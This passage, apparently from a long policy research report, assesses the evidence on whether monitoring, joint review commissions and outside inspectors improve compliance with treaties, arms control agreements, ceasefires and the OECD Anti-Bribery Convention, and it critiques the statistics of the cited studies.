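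A second difficulty is that testing each mechanism separately against zero does not show whether one has a larger effect than another. In a hypothetical study, the estimated effect might be 0.25 standard deviations for enforcement and 0.15 for oversight, each with a margin of error of 0.2 either way. Only the first interval excludes zero, so a summary would report that enforcement works and that oversight shows no association. But the difference between the estimates is only 0.10, with a margin of about 0.28, so the data would not show that enforcement was better than oversight. To conclude that enforcement matters more, researchers have to test the difference directly.

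Hoffman and colleagues also had to put very different outcomes, such as tonnes of sulphur and cases of torture, on one scale. They planned to divide each effect by the standard deviation of its outcome. According to Poirier and Hoffman, the finished review instead converted outcomes to z-statistics. A z-statistic is usually an estimate divided by its standard error, so it reflects both the size of the effect and the precision of the study. A treaty that cut pollution by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5, would have a z-statistic of 4. One that cut it by 10%, with a standard error of 8, would have a z-statistic of only 1.25, even though it may well have done more good.

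Original studies that counted recorded violations may also make oversight look less effective than it is, because better detection raises the count. The harmful effects found for the Convention on the Rights of the Child may partly reflect the changing standards that Fariss found in human rights reports, although those would not so easily explain an increase in child labour. Another explanation, suggested by Poirier and Hoffman, is that repressive governments sign to win diplomatic favour and face few consequences afterwards.

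Governments also don't assign enforcement mechanisms to treaties at random. They may accept sanctions only in treaties whose terms they already expect to meet, which would make enforcement look effective even if it were never used. Penalties may also not be essential. In an interview published as Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier said that trade and finance treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism. This may be because, as Dai points out, exporters report violations themselves.

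Studies that measured a treaty's effect from signature found larger effects than those that measured it from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that the contact and shared expectations created by negotiating and signing a treaty may change governments more than the later legal steps do. If so, an early joint review might prolong that contact. But a government may also sign because it has already begun to change its policy, and a study that measures from signature would credit the treaty with that change. The review of these studies also found weaker effects for treaties negotiated in larger forums, perhaps because drafters dilute the terms until everyone can agree.

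The review excludes bilateral treaties, so it omits most nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow, as well as the situation in which two rivals could most easily review each other's conduct. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance that lack enforcement mechanisms are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort". The pooled results justify doubt about adding a routine reporting duty to a weak treaty, but they do not support such a general conclusion about inspection or joint review, which the review did not test separately.

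### Nineteen arms control agreements in Europe

A narrower comparison avoids some of this mixing. Lippert's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (2025; relevant chapters first published as articles in 2024), examined agreements between rivals that limited weapons such as tanks, ships and aircraft, or restricted where troops could go. Its first data set contained nineteen agreements or groups of agreements, from the peace treaties after the First World War to the Minsk agreements on Ukraine.

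Lippert scored delegation in each agreement by giving up to one point for each of nine features. Eight concerned the implementing body: whether it could change its own mandate, take decisions without the parties' consent, employ independent staff, judge compliance, enforce the agreement, draw on substantial resources, monitor, and inspect sites. The ninth was whether states from outside the rivalry took part. The 1999 agreement that ended the Kosovo conflict scored highest, with seven points. Four agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty, scored zero because the parties carried out every task themselves or did not do it at all.

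Each agreement received a success score of 0, 0.5 or 1, based mainly on whether the parties went to war over the subject of the agreement and how long the agreement lasted. Nine agreements succeeded fully, six succeeded partly and four failed.

Total delegation predicted success poorly. It accounts for 12% of the variation in the success scores, a correlation of about 0.35. (Lippert calls 0.12 the correlation coefficient in the conclusion, but it is the square of the coefficient.) Without the point for outside states, the other eight features together account for only about 6%.

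The presence of outside states made a much larger difference. The nine agreements with outside states were the interwar Svalbard, Åland, Lausanne and Montreux agreements and the later ones on the Balkans, Northern Ireland, Kosovo, Georgia and Ukraine. Eight succeeded fully and the Minsk agreements on Ukraine failed, for a mean success of 0.89. The ten agreements without outside states had one full success, six partial successes and three failures, for a mean of 0.40. If the nine full successes had been distributed at random among the nineteen agreements, the probability of at least eight falling in the group with outside states would have been about one in a thousand.

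Agreements that gave an international organisation a substantial role were also more successful on average, though the gap was smaller. The ten that did so had a mean success of 0.80, against 0.44 for the other nine.

Lippert proposes two explanations. First, a state that breaks an agreement with its rival may lose little if relations are already bad, but it risks more if countries outside the rivalry have also signed, because it may push them towards the other side. Second, outside states can help carry out the agreement by holding information or settling disputes as neutral parties. In the detection model, the first effect raises the loss that follows detection, while the second could raise the chance of detection or reduce false alarms.

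### Monitors and co-signatories

Many of Lippert's outside states did no monitoring. The Svalbard Treaty, for example, counts as involving outside states because countries such as Japan, South Africa and New Zealand signed it, though none had a direct stake in the islands. A state that signs an agreement also becomes a party to it, so the result for outside states can't simply be applied to agencies that are not parties. The scores for monitoring and inspection are more relevant to how third-party monitoring affects compliance.

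Agreements with a body that could monitor had a mean success of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for the rest. Agreements with a body that could inspect on site had a mean of 0.75, compared with 0.55 for the rest. The monitoring and inspection scores cover only what a joint or outside body could do. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), for example, scores zero for inspection because it created no inspectorate of its own, although its parties inspected each other's forces.

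Splitting the agreements by both outside states and monitoring gives the following means, with the number of agreements in brackets.

| | Body with monitoring powers | No such body |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside states involved** | 0.83 (6) | 1.00 (3) |
| **No outside states involved** | 0.67 (3) | 0.29 (7) |

Agreements in which outside states took part did well with or without monitoring. Among those without outside states, monitored agreements succeeded more often than unmonitored ones. The numbers are far too small to conclude that monitoring and outside involvement can substitute for each other. The three monitored agreements without outside states are the two postwar settlements imposed on defeated countries and the 1954 arrangements for the Western European Union, whose members were former enemies that had become allies. None of them shows how well monitoring would work between two undefeated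 rivals.

### How far the result depends on coding

Success in Lippert's sense can differ sharply from compliance. Britain and Germany largely observed their 1935 naval agreement until Germany renounced it in 1939, according to a historian Lippert cites, but the agreement counts as a failure because it soon ended in war. The 2008 ceasefire plan for Georgia counts as a full success because Russia and Georgia have not gone back to war. The plan required Russian forces to return to their pre-conflict positions and numbers, yet Russia still controls the territory it wanted, and the European Union's monitors work mostly on the Georgian side. One could reasonably say the agreement failed to secure what its text required.

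Other codings are also open to dispute. The NATO-led force that implemented the Kosovo agreement was also one of its two parties, and NATO had just defeated Yugoslavia, so the force was not neutral in the ordinary sense. The three interwar agreements that succeeded with low delegation scores were those on Svalbard and Åland and the Montreux Convention, which replaced the Lausanne agreement on the Turkish Straits. Lippert acknowledges that these three did not primarily involve rival states or try to balance military power. Lippert also says there might be grounds for excluding the Belfast and Western European Union agreements, because they were between former rivals.

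The next table applies these changes one after another. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Mean success with outside states | Mean success without |
|---|---|---|
| Lippert's scores | 0.89 (9) | 0.40 (10) |
| Georgia counts as a failure | 0.78 (9) | 0.40 (10) |
| Leave out Svalbard, Åland, Lausanne and Montreux | 0.60 (5) | 0.40 (10) |
| Leave out Belfast and the Western European Union | 0.50 (4) | 0.33 (9) |
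| Kosovo moves to the group without outside states | 0.33 (3) | 0.40 (10) |

Each of these changes either works against outside states or leaves out cases that favour them, so the bottom row is a harsh test rather than a best estimate. The result holds if Georgia is scored differently. It shrinks considerably when the comparison excludes islands and straits that few governments wanted to fight over, and recoding a single agreement can then remove it.

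Selection could also account for much of the original gap, if outside states prefer to sign settlements that already look stable. Or it could hide part of their effect, if they step in where fighting has just stopped and the parties distrust each other. The data cannot separate these possibilities for recent decades, because all five agreements made since 1996 involved outside states. Those agreements have also had less time to fail than the interwar ones. Lippert does not claim causation, and attributes the outcomes to many factors besides delegation.

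### Two agreements that failed differently

The CFE Treaty and the Minsk agreements show why the amount of delegation predicts so little.

NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed the CFE Treaty in 1990 to balance the two alliances' conventional forces by limiting five categories of equipment. Its joint commission, the Joint Consultative Group, had no permanent staff or headquarters, and the treaty received only 0.25 points for delegation. The military balance changed when the Warsaw Pact dissolved and several of its members joined NATO. The parties signed an adapted treaty in 1999, but it never entered into force, and Russia withdrew from the original in 2023. Lippert scores the treaty as a partial success.

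A stronger monitor might have given better information on the number of tanks in Europe, but it could not have decided how to divide the limits after the alliances changed. The parties needed to renegotiate, and a joint commission is one place to do that, but regular discussion was not enough in this case. The commission met for decades without securing a revision that all the parties would bring into force.

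The Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015, which were meant to end the fighting in eastern Ukraine, had far more outside help. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) sent a monitoring mission. It had substantial resources and could adapt to unexpected events, as it did after Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was shot down. The agreements tied for the second-highest delegation score, with 6.5 points. The parties never fully carried them out, and Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 ended them.

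The monitors had no enforcement power. More independent monitors would probably not have changed the outcome if, as Lippert suggests, Russia saw any loss of influence over Ukraine as a threat to its core security interests. This matches the case in the theory section where the expected prize is so large that even likely detection does not deter violations. However, one failed agreement cannot show that monitoring was useless while it lasted, because nobody knows how much fighting there would have been without the mission.

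### Combinations of conditions

Adding up points assumes that each feature matters by itself and to the same extent. Lippert therefore also grouped agreements by their combinations of features and checked whether those with the same combination had the same outcome. This method, qualitative comparative analysis, suits data sets that are too large for detailed narrative comparison and too small for ordinary statistics. It can show that a clause works only alongside certain other features.

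The second data set had 22 agreements, including new entries for Cyprus, Transdniestria and the 1990 settlement on Germany. Thirteen counted as full successes. Lippert recorded whether each agreement delegated substantial powers, limited a country's forces nationwide, demilitarised a particular area, or involved a rivalry between great powers.

Three combinations led only to success:

- delegation, with no demilitarised area and no great-power rivalry (the Balkans and the Western European Union);
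- delegation, with no nationwide limits and no great-power rivalry (Cyprus, Transdniestria, Northern Ireland and, again, the Western European Union);
- a demilitarised area within a great-power rivalry, with neither delegation nor nationwide limits (Svalbard, Åland, Lausanne and Montreux).

Together these account for about half of the success in the data. The more important combination here among those linked with failure was great-power rivalry and nationwide limits, without delegation or a demilitarised area. It covered the London and Anglo-German naval agreements, the CFE Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The CFE and INF treaties were partial successes on Lippert's scale, so the combination does not always end in complete failure.

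Neither of the successful combinations that include delegation involves great-power rivals. Mean success scores from the same data show the same pattern when delegation is defined as a score above 0.5.

| | With delegation | Without delegation |
|---|---|---|
| **Great-power rivalry** | 0.68 (5) | 0.64 (10) |
| **No great-power rivalry** | 1.00 (5) | 0.20 (2) |

Outside great-power rivalries, agreements with delegation were much more successful than those without it, although one side of that comparison consists of two agreements between Finland and Soviet Russia. Inside great-power rivalries, delegation made almost no difference on average. These results are less encouraging for agreements between powerful rivals than those from the first data set, even though both data sets come from the same author.

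In this data set, the only agreements that combined great-power rivalry, nationwide limits and substantial delegation were the settlements that the victors of the two world wars imposed on the losers. No undefeated great power gave an outside body substantial authority over limits on its national forces. The CFE Treaty lacked such a body and unravelled, but there is no similar treaty that had one to compare it with.

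The Kosovo, Georgia and Minsk agreements also had the same combination of conditions (delegation, a demilitarised area, great-power rivalry and no nationwide limits), but Kosovo and Georgia counted as successes and Minsk as a failure. Lippert's explanation is that Russia could accept the settlements in Kosovo and Georgia but not a loss of influence in Ukraine. That seems right, but it relies on a government's intentions, which none of the recorded conditions captures.

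The success scores are also uncertain. The settlements after the Second World War score 0.5 in the first data set and 1 in the second. Disarmament may have helped prevent another war with the defeated countries, but some of them quickly became allies of their former enemies, so it is hard to know how much the arms clauses contributed. With so few agreements, one such judgement can noticeably change an average.

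### Why the two comparisons seem to disagree

Hoffman and colleagues find that enforcement helps but oversight does not. In Lippert's nineteen agreements, enforcement seems to make no difference, since the three whose implementing body had enforcement powers had a mean success of 0.67, compared with 0.63 for the others. Outside states and international organisations do appear to matter in these agreements.

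Much of the disagreement between the pooled review and Lippert comes from using similar terms for different things. Enforcement in the pooled review usually means that members can impose a sanction or expel a violator from a treaty they joined voluntarily. In all three of Lippert's cases, a coalition was enforcing terms after defeating a country in war. A treaty counts as effective in the pooled review if the original studies link it to better outcomes, such as less pollution. Lippert mostly asks whether peace held and doesn't estimate what would have happened without an agreement, so peace over Svalbard counts as a success even if nobody would have fought over the islands anyway.

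The two results could be compatible. Outside states that sign an agreement may increase the diplomatic loss from breaking it, a penalty that does not appear in any enforcement clause. If so, both comparisons suggest that the consequences of a detected violation matter at least as much as the quality of monitoring. This explanation is also consistent with the failure of the Minsk agreements, but it remains a hypothesis because neither comparison measured how much violators expected to lose.

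For now, the pooled review is better evidence that ordinary oversight clauses often achieve little, because it draws on many studies that tried to estimate effects. Lippert's comparison is closer to agreements between armed rivals, but its central finding depends on a few cases and concerns outside participation more than outside monitoring.

### No direct evidence on the timing of the first review

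Neither comparison separates agreements with an early joint review from those with a later one, and no statistical study appears to have isolated the effect of holding the first joint review sooner. The closest research covers review mechanisms more generally. *Understanding Pledge and Review*, by Raiser, Çalı and Flachsland, draws together studies of these mechanisms in human rights, trade, labour and monetary policy. It looks for common factors that influence their performance, to apply the lessons to the Paris Agreement on climate change.

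Such a study would be difficult. Treaties that schedule an early review may also schedule frequent ones, and under the detection model the interval between later reviews can matter more than the date of the first. Negotiators may also ask for an early meeting because they distrust each other or because the text leaves many issues unsettled, so early review could be correlated with problems without causing them.

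Comparisons can also mislead because only agreements that survive until their scheduled review can hold it. Suppose 100 agreements schedule their first review for the fifth year and 30 collapse before then. The 70 that hold the review necessarily outlast the other 30, so a researcher who compared agreements by whether a review took place would conclude that review makes agreements last, even if the meetings achieved nothing. A fair comparison would group agreements by the review date set in their texts and include those that collapsed before that date.

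Such a test would also need many more cases than Lippert had. If 60% of agreements with late reviews succeeded and early review raised the figure to 80%, a study would need about 80 agreements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a smaller benefit would require more agreements. There may not be enough comparable security agreements to run the test.

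Researchers could make more reliable comparisons by using delays unrelated to the agreement. If a pandemic or a venue problem postponed the first review for some parties but not others, differences in their later conduct would be less likely to reflect how cooperative they already were. Similarly, when reviews examine countries one at a time in random order, researchers could compare countries examined early with those first examined years later.

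## Statistical studies of ceasefires and peace accords

Researchers who study how wars end have recorded details that the comparisons across treaties mostly left out. They record separately whether the former enemies set up a joint commission and whether outsiders had a role in monitoring or enforcement. They also record when an agreement broke down, which distinguishes a ceasefire that held for thirty years from one that held for a week. These studies do not isolate early joint review clauses, but joint commissions are closely related. Because the parties have just been fighting each other, these agreements are a hard test of whether review and monitoring can work between enemies.

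### Ceasefires between states

In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) examined how long peace lasted after international wars that ended between 1946 and 1997. She used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that war resumes at a given moment among ceasefires that have held until then. This method can include ceasefires that were still holding when the study ended, even though their full duration was unknown. Small changes in this risk add up over time. A constant risk of 10% a year would leave 35% of ceasefires intact after ten years, while a 5% risk would leave 60%.

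Fortna found that stronger agreements made peace last longer, after adjusting for how decisively one side had won, the toll of the war, the relative power of the two sides and other conditions that affect the chances of peace. The measures that mattered included demilitarised zones, peacekeeping, explicit third-party guarantees and joint commissions for resolving disputes.

In her account, joint commissions and outside monitors address different problems. After a war, soldiers often remain close to the enemy while normal diplomatic contact has stopped. A patrol that strays over the line, or a commander who ignores orders, can start a cycle of retaliation that neither government wants. A commission gives the two sides a place to settle such an incident before it grows.

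Outside monitors matter less for detecting violations in ceasefires and peace accords than in most other agreements, because an attack is hard to hide once it starts and governments rely on their own intelligence for warning. Monitors are mainly useful for establishing who started the fighting. Each side will blame the other, and without a neutral witness other governments cannot tell aggression from legitimate retaliation. A credible witness therefore makes the aggressor more likely to lose aid and support. In the detection model, having such a witness lowers the rate of false alarms and raises the loss that follows a violation.

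Fortna's later work found that states usually put more effort into keeping the peace after the wars where peace is hardest to maintain. This finding counts against the objection that enemies accept strong measures only when they already expect peace to hold. If so, a simple comparison of ceasefires with and without these measures would understate their effect. Suppose that, without a commission, 60% of difficult ceasefires and 20% of easy ones fail within five years, and that a commission halves both rates. If the parties set up commissions in 80 of 100 difficult cases and 20 of 100 easy ones, the overall failure rate is 26% with a commission and 28% without, even though a commission halves the risk for each kind of ceasefire.

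Adjusting for how hard peace was to keep does not account for each side's private intentions. Fortna accepts that agreeing to strong measures signals peaceful intentions. But she argues that the signal is believable only because the measures make a new war harder to start or leave an attacker worse off, so the measures themselves help keep the peace even if they are also a signal. This argument is convincing for demilitarised zones and verification, but less so for a joint commission, because even a government planning an attack could join one and give up little.

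### Carrying out peace accords

A ceasefire mainly requires the parties to stop fighting, but a peace accord may also require elections, land reform or a new police force. Researchers can therefore measure how much of an accord the parties carry out. The Peace Accords Matrix, a project at the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute for International Peace Studies, tracks 51 types of provision in 34 comprehensive accords that ended civil wars after 1989.

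In the project's data on accords negotiated between 1989 and 2012, three safeguards were associated with fuller implementation: verification, a procedure for resolving disputes, and transitional power-sharing, meaning a government of the main negotiating parties that ends once the country holds elections. All three may reduce suspicion and help former enemies work together. But power-sharing does more than provide information, because it puts each side inside the government that has to carry out the accord. The selection effect could also explain part of the association.

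Researchers at the Kroc Institute took a much less favourable view of joint commissions when they reviewed past verification for the negotiators in Colombia. For three decades, the usual arrangement had been a commission with equal numbers from each side, sometimes joined by foreign representatives. The researchers concluded that such commissions had a place in a peace process but were often seriously dysfunctional because of their partisan membership and conflicting mandates. They advised against relying on joint commissions for impartial verification.

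They also found that past verification bodies, joint or otherwise, had concentrated on disarmament and the first few years, often giving less attention to slower social and economic commitments. They knew of no verification body that had published the raw material behind its judgements. These criticisms are plausible, but the institute making them was also proposing an alternative, which it later ran.

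### A university monitor in Colombia

The 2016 peace agreement between Colombia's government and the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) gave the Kroc Institute a formal role. The signatories asked for an independent way to identify progress and difficulties in real time, according to *On the Front Lines of Sustaining Peace in Colombia*, an account on the website of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). The institute was to pass its findings to the national and international committees that monitor and verify the accord. This makes it a non-party agency in the sense used here. It is unusual because it is part of a university, and states more often give this work to an international organisation.

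The institute's researchers divided the accord into 578 commitments. Each had to be separate from the others, measurable, and observable without relying too heavily on what officials said. Every month the researchers score each commitment from 0 (not started) to 3 (complete). A score of 2 means the commitment has progressed enough to have a realistic chance of completion.

The score for the commitment to create a special unit to search for missing people rose from 1 to 3 between April 2017 and September 2018, as the unit acquired a legal basis, then a budget and director, and finally staff and active cases. The score for a fund that was supposed to distribute three million hectares of land over twelve years stayed at 1 after the fund had distributed about 244,000 hectares, or 8% of the total. The score for a bill to temporarily waive criminal proceedings for small farmers linked to illicit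 crops rose to 1 in 2019 and returned to 0 when the bill was withdrawn in 2021.

In the institute's data, more than half of the commitments were complete or on course, and those on ending the conflict had advanced much further than those on its underlying causes. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, described progress at the halfway point of the accord's fifteen-year programme as slow. Partial implementation has still been enough to keep the peace between the signatories, although conflicts with other armed groups continue.

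These data record compliance in detail, but they cannot show what the monitoring changed, because the institute monitors all 578 commitments. Fortna makes a similar criticism of case studies of individual peacekeeping missions, which either ignore whether the mission made a difference or rely on a usually unstated judgment about what would have happened without it.

The institute's researchers compared commitments that received different amounts of international support. Twelve provisions of the accord assign international organisations to help with particular subjects. The Netherlands Institute for Multiparty Democracy, for example, acted as technical secretariat for an electoral mission that the accord required. For each of the other 566 commitments, the researchers counted the passages in their documents that linked it to this support. Commitments with more links had higher implementation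 scores at the end of each of the first five years, and the association was strongest in the first year.

They estimate that the probability of full implementation after one year is 11% for a commitment with no links and 93% for one with five. The second figure is probably too high. It matches their published coefficient only if "five" means five units on their logarithmic scale, or well over a hundred links. No commitment had more than 51. If they used the natural logarithm of one plus the number of links, the same coefficient gives about 40% for five links.

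Even that may overstate the effect of outside support. A commitment that nobody is working on produces few documents, so the number of links partly measures progress. International organisations may also have put more effort into commitments that the government was already willing to carry out. The researchers value international involvement partly because it makes inaction more damaging to leaders' reputations, but running a secretariat is practical help that could speed up implementation even if nobody were watching.

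### Civil war ceasefires

Results for civil war ceasefires are much less encouraging. Park (2023), in *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war cease-fire agreements?*, studied 50 such agreements from 1989 to 2008, 35 of which were signed while the war continued. Park recorded whether each text provided for a joint committee, third-party enforcement, or outsiders limited to tasks such as monitoring and investigating alleged violations. She also scored the flexibility of the terms from 0 to 5 and used hazard analysis to estimate the risk of violation.

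The table gives her estimates from a model that includes all of these provisions, with time counted from the day the ceasefire took effect. The intervals are calculated from her coefficients and standard errors.

| Provision | Estimated risk of violation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional point for flexibility | 46% higher | 11% to 92% higher |
| Third-party enforcement | 74% lower | 95% lower to 37% higher |
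| Joint committee | 6% lower | 53% lower to 91% higher |
| Outside monitoring without enforcement | 10% lower | 54% lower to 80% higher |

Adding flexibility to Park's model barely changes the estimated reduction in risk from third-party enforcement, which falls from 79% to 74%. The estimate was barely significant at the 10% level before the change and narrowly missed that level after it. Park concludes that enforcement no longer helps once flexibility is taken into account, but the evidence for enforcement was weak to begin with and became only slightly weaker.

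The results for joint committees and monitoring are also too imprecise to show that these provisions do nothing. Given its wide margins of error, Park's study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the provision cut the risk of violation by more than 60%.

Still, in the raw figures, the parties violated 90% of the ceasefires that provided for a joint committee, and half of those violations came within eleven days of the ceasefire taking effect. A committee could hardly have met by then. Park's data do not show whether the parties ever set up the committees they had promised, so these failures are better evidence of what including a committee in the text achieves than of what a working committee can do.

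Fortna and Park also measured different outcomes. Fortna measured the time until war resumed, and Park measured the time until the first confirmed armed action by a signatory. If a commission meets after a skirmish and prevents a war, Fortna would count the peace as intact, while Park would already have recorded a violation. Since joint commissions mostly deal with incidents after they happen, Park's measure misses much of the good they might do.

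Outside monitors may also raise the number of recorded violations in Park's data, because she counted one side's accusation only if another party to the conflict or someone outside the fighting backed it up.

There is some contrary evidence from civil wars. Fontana (2020) repeated an influential study of power-sharing and negotiated agreements and found that commissions, which earlier researchers had overlooked, were important in the long term. But a commission that shares power may do far more than review compliance, so this finding supports joint review only indirectly.

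### Correction or renegotiation

Park's result on flexibility raises the concern that an early joint review meant to correct mistakes could be used to reopen the bargain. If the parties expect new terms soon, they may hold back from carrying out the current ones, or fight to improve their position before the talks.

This incentive could be strong under the detection model. Suppose a state gains g by seizing something that the agreement does not allow it to take. If it can keep the gain for only one period, the temptation is g. Now suppose there is also a one-in-five chance that the parties will meet and agree to let the state keep the same gain in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, those later gains would be worth 9g if they were certain, so a one-in-five chance of them adds 1.8g and raises the total temptation to 2.8g. A review that might legalise a violation can therefore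 do more harm than a moderate improvement in detection can offset.

Park's flexibility score is only a rough test of this concern, however. It gives a point for each of the following:

- a clause that allows the parties to amend particular terms;
- a clause that allows them to amend the agreement as a whole;
- planned talks on unfinished details;
- planned talks on new issues;
- the absence of a statement that the agreement is binding.

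Only nine of the 50 ceasefires had a binding statement, so the other 41 each received a point for not having one. Those points make up 41 of the 104 in the whole sample, planned talks another 41, and amendment clauses the remaining 22. Park does not estimate each feature's effect separately, so her result could come largely from amendment clauses or from parties that avoided a firm commitment.

None of these points is for a meeting to review how the parties have behaved. The closest item is planned talks on unfinished details. In El Salvador, for example, the government and the rebels scheduled a meeting to negotiate the timetable for carrying out their agreements and the dismantling of the rebels' military structure. Liberia's 2003 ceasefire called for talks on a comprehensive peace agreement within thirty days, covering subjects such as elections and a transitional government. Each type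 of meeting earns one point, although the first mostly completes an existing agreement and the second creates a new one.

Planned talks may also result from an unsettled dispute rather than cause violations. Park gives the example of the Syrian ceasefire of December 2016, which the parties signed without much progress on a political settlement and intended as preparation for negotiations the following month. She adjusts for whether the war had already ended when the parties signed, but warns that unobserved differences could remain and urges caution in treating the association as causal.

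The effect of an early review therefore probably depends on what the meeting can change. A review limited to checking conduct, clarifying terms and agreeing on repairs gives a party less reason to change the situation in its favour beforehand than one that can rewrite the main limits. Review and amendment can't be fully separated, since clarifying an ambiguous term can also favour one side, and no one has directly tested the effect of separating them. But Park's results are a good reason to keep the first review separate from the amendment procedure, and much weaker evidence against holding a review at all.

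### Armed groups, troops and aid

Rebel groups are often less able than governments to keep a promise, even when their leaders want to, but governments fighting civil wars can have the same difficulty. Sierra Leone's government signed an agreement with the Revolutionary United Front in November 1996, but its own army did not support the terms, and a coup the following May made the agreement obsolete. In 64% of Park's ceasefires, some armed groups had not signed. A joint review brings together the signatories, so it can do little about a faction that rejects the agreement or was never part of it.

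A ceasefire may also require one side, usually the rebels, to give up its weapons. Park argues that this undermines the logic of a repeated game, because a disarmed group may be unable to respond to even one violation. Most treaties between states leave every party able to retaliate. But if one violation could give a state a decisive advantage, the other states would be in much the same position as the rebels, and the poor record of civil war ceasefires would be more relevant.

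Outsiders in these agreements often do more than provide information. Peacekeepers can separate two armies, a guarantor may threaten to retaliate, and international organisations bring money and staff. Park at least estimates the effect of enforcement separately from that of other outside roles, and her estimate for enforcement is much larger. But the difference between the two estimates is too uncertain to show that enforcement works better, and the failure of the Minsk agreements does not settle the question either.

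Finally, a ceasefire forbids conduct that is usually easy to see. Soldiers on both sides often already know that shooting has started, so monitors mainly have to establish who fired and whether it was deliberate. These studies therefore provide useful evidence on whether commissions and neutral witnesses can stop an open dispute from growing, but little evidence on whether inspectors would find a weapons programme or research project that a government was trying to hide.

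## Studies within single agreements: peer review, reporting and outside inspectors

Comparisons across treaties and ceasefires involve agreements with different parties, terms and histories. When a single agreement changes its review procedure, most of these stay the same, so researchers can compare conduct before and after the change.

Conduct may also change for unrelated reasons, such as an economic boom, so the best of these studies add a comparison group that the new procedure does not cover. They measure how much conduct changed in each group and subtract one change from the other. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the part of the selection effect that comes from fixed differences between the groups, such as the greater wealth of the states that joined. But it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new procedure, which nobody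 can check directly.

### Peer review of laws against foreign bribery

The Anti-Bribery Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, entered into force in February 1999. Each party must make it a crime for its firms to bribe foreign officials. The United States had banned such bribery in 1977, and American firms complained that they were losing business to foreign rivals that could still pay bribes. The same problem discourages enforcement today, because a government that prosecutes its own exporters may help their competitors.

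Officials from other member states review each party's record, with help from the OECD's staff. In Phase 1, they checked whether each party's laws met the convention's requirements. Phase 2, which began in 2002, covered how the parties applied those laws, and Phase 3 covered whether they were investigating and punishing firms. The reviewers set the Phase 3 timetable in December 2009, with reviews from June 2010 to June 2015, so every government knew in advance when it would be reviewed. The reports discuss individual cases, and the state under review cannot block its report. In Australia's Phase 3 report, for example, the reviewers complained that 28 referrals to the federal police had produced only one case that led to prosecutions.

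Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, tested whether Phase 3 changed what firms did by studying foreign firms in Vietnam. Vietnam is not a party to the convention, but about 59% of its foreign investors came from countries that are, including Japan and South Korea. Most of the others came from places outside the convention, such as Taiwan, China and Singapore.

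### How to ask firms about bribes

A firm that fears prosecution at home has a reason to bribe less, but also a reason to hide the bribes it pays. Jensen and Malesky found signs of such hiding in their survey, where the share of firms from signatory countries that declined to answer a direct question about bribery rose from about 26% before Phase 3 to 33% afterwards. A researcher who relied on that question could have mistaken silence for better conduct and overestimated the agreement's success. Fariss found the opposite bias in human rights scores.

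The researchers used a list experiment, which lets a manager report a bribe without admitting to it. They randomly divided firms into two groups. Managers in one group received a list of harmless activities, and managers in the other received the same list with bribery added. Each manager said only how many of the listed activities the firm had engaged in.

Suppose 100 managers receive a list of three harmless activities and report engaging in 160 in total. Another 100 managers receive the same list plus bribery, and report 185. Because managers were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have engaged in about the same number of harmless activities, so the extra 25 must come from bribery. About 25% of the firms paid bribes, but nobody can tell which ones unless a manager reports all four activities, and few managers did.

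The harmless items in the Vietnamese survey were following the licensing procedures on a website, hiring a local law or consulting firm, and looking for a domestic partner that had already registered. The longer list also included paying an "informal charge" to speed up registration. Firms given the shorter list reported an average of 1.629 activities, and those given the longer list reported 1.882. The difference implies that about 25% had paid a bribe to register.

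### Bribery before and after 2010

A firm normally registers only once, so Jensen and Malesky could not follow the same firm over time. Instead, they compared firms that registered before 2010 with those that registered later. The estimated share that paid bribes fell from 30% to 22% among firms from signatory countries, but rose from 21% to nearly 27% among other firms. Signatories' firms improved by about 14 percentage points relative to the rest.

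After adjusting for survey year and each firm's industry, ownership, size and location, Jensen and Malesky found a relative improvement of 19.3 percentage points among signatories' firms. Bribery by these firms fell by only 4.9 points, and the rest of the difference came from a 14.4-point rise among non-signatories' firms, although Jensen and Malesky sometimes describe the full 19.3 points as a fall.

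They then divided the signatories by whether their authorities had investigated or punished any foreign bribery in the previous year. The table shows estimates from the models with the same adjustments. The intervals and the last column are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Home country of the firm | Change relative to non-signatories' firms (percentage points) | 95% interval | Change in the group's own bribery |
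|---|---|---|---|
| All signatories | −19.3 | −34 to −5 | −4.9 |
| Signatories with some enforcement | −22.5 | −40 to −5 | −8.1 |
| Signatories with no enforcement | −13.9 | −33 to +6 | +0.5 |
| Non-signatories | (comparison group) | | +14.4 |

Bribery fell only among firms whose home countries enforced the law. Jensen and Malesky conclude that concern for reputation stopped firms based in non-enforcing countries from bribing more, but that only a risk of punishment made firms bribe less. That reading is reasonable, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish it, because the two groups of signatories differ by less than nine points and each estimate has a margin of error of 17 points or more.

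A comparison of four Asian investors, all rich and export-oriented economies, gives better evidence that peer review can work without much enforcement at home. Firms from the two signatories, Japan and South Korea, improved by about 21 points relative to those from Taiwan and Singapore, although the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International rated both as poor enforcers of the convention. Taiwan's absence from the convention is weak evidence of its attitude to bribery, because its dispute with China makes it hard for Taiwan to join international organisations. However, Japanese and Korean firms may have feared prosecution abroad, because the United States often punishes foreign companies.

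The results for government contracts are much less clear. About 19% of firms that competed for such contracts had paid a kickback. Signatories' firms were about 14 percentage points less likely to have done so in the preferred model, but the difference was not statistically significant in every version of the model. The survey covered contracts in the previous year, so it has no data on the same groups before Phase 3, and signatories' firms may always have paid fewer kickbacks.

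The list experiment also missed bribes paid through intermediaries. A firm can hire a local consultant, pay a single bill and avoid asking how the consultant obtained the licence. The convention forbids this, but hiring a consultant was one of the harmless items on the list. If stricter review led firms to pay bribes through intermediaries, the survey would have shown a false improvement in compliance.

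### Leakage to firms outside the agreement

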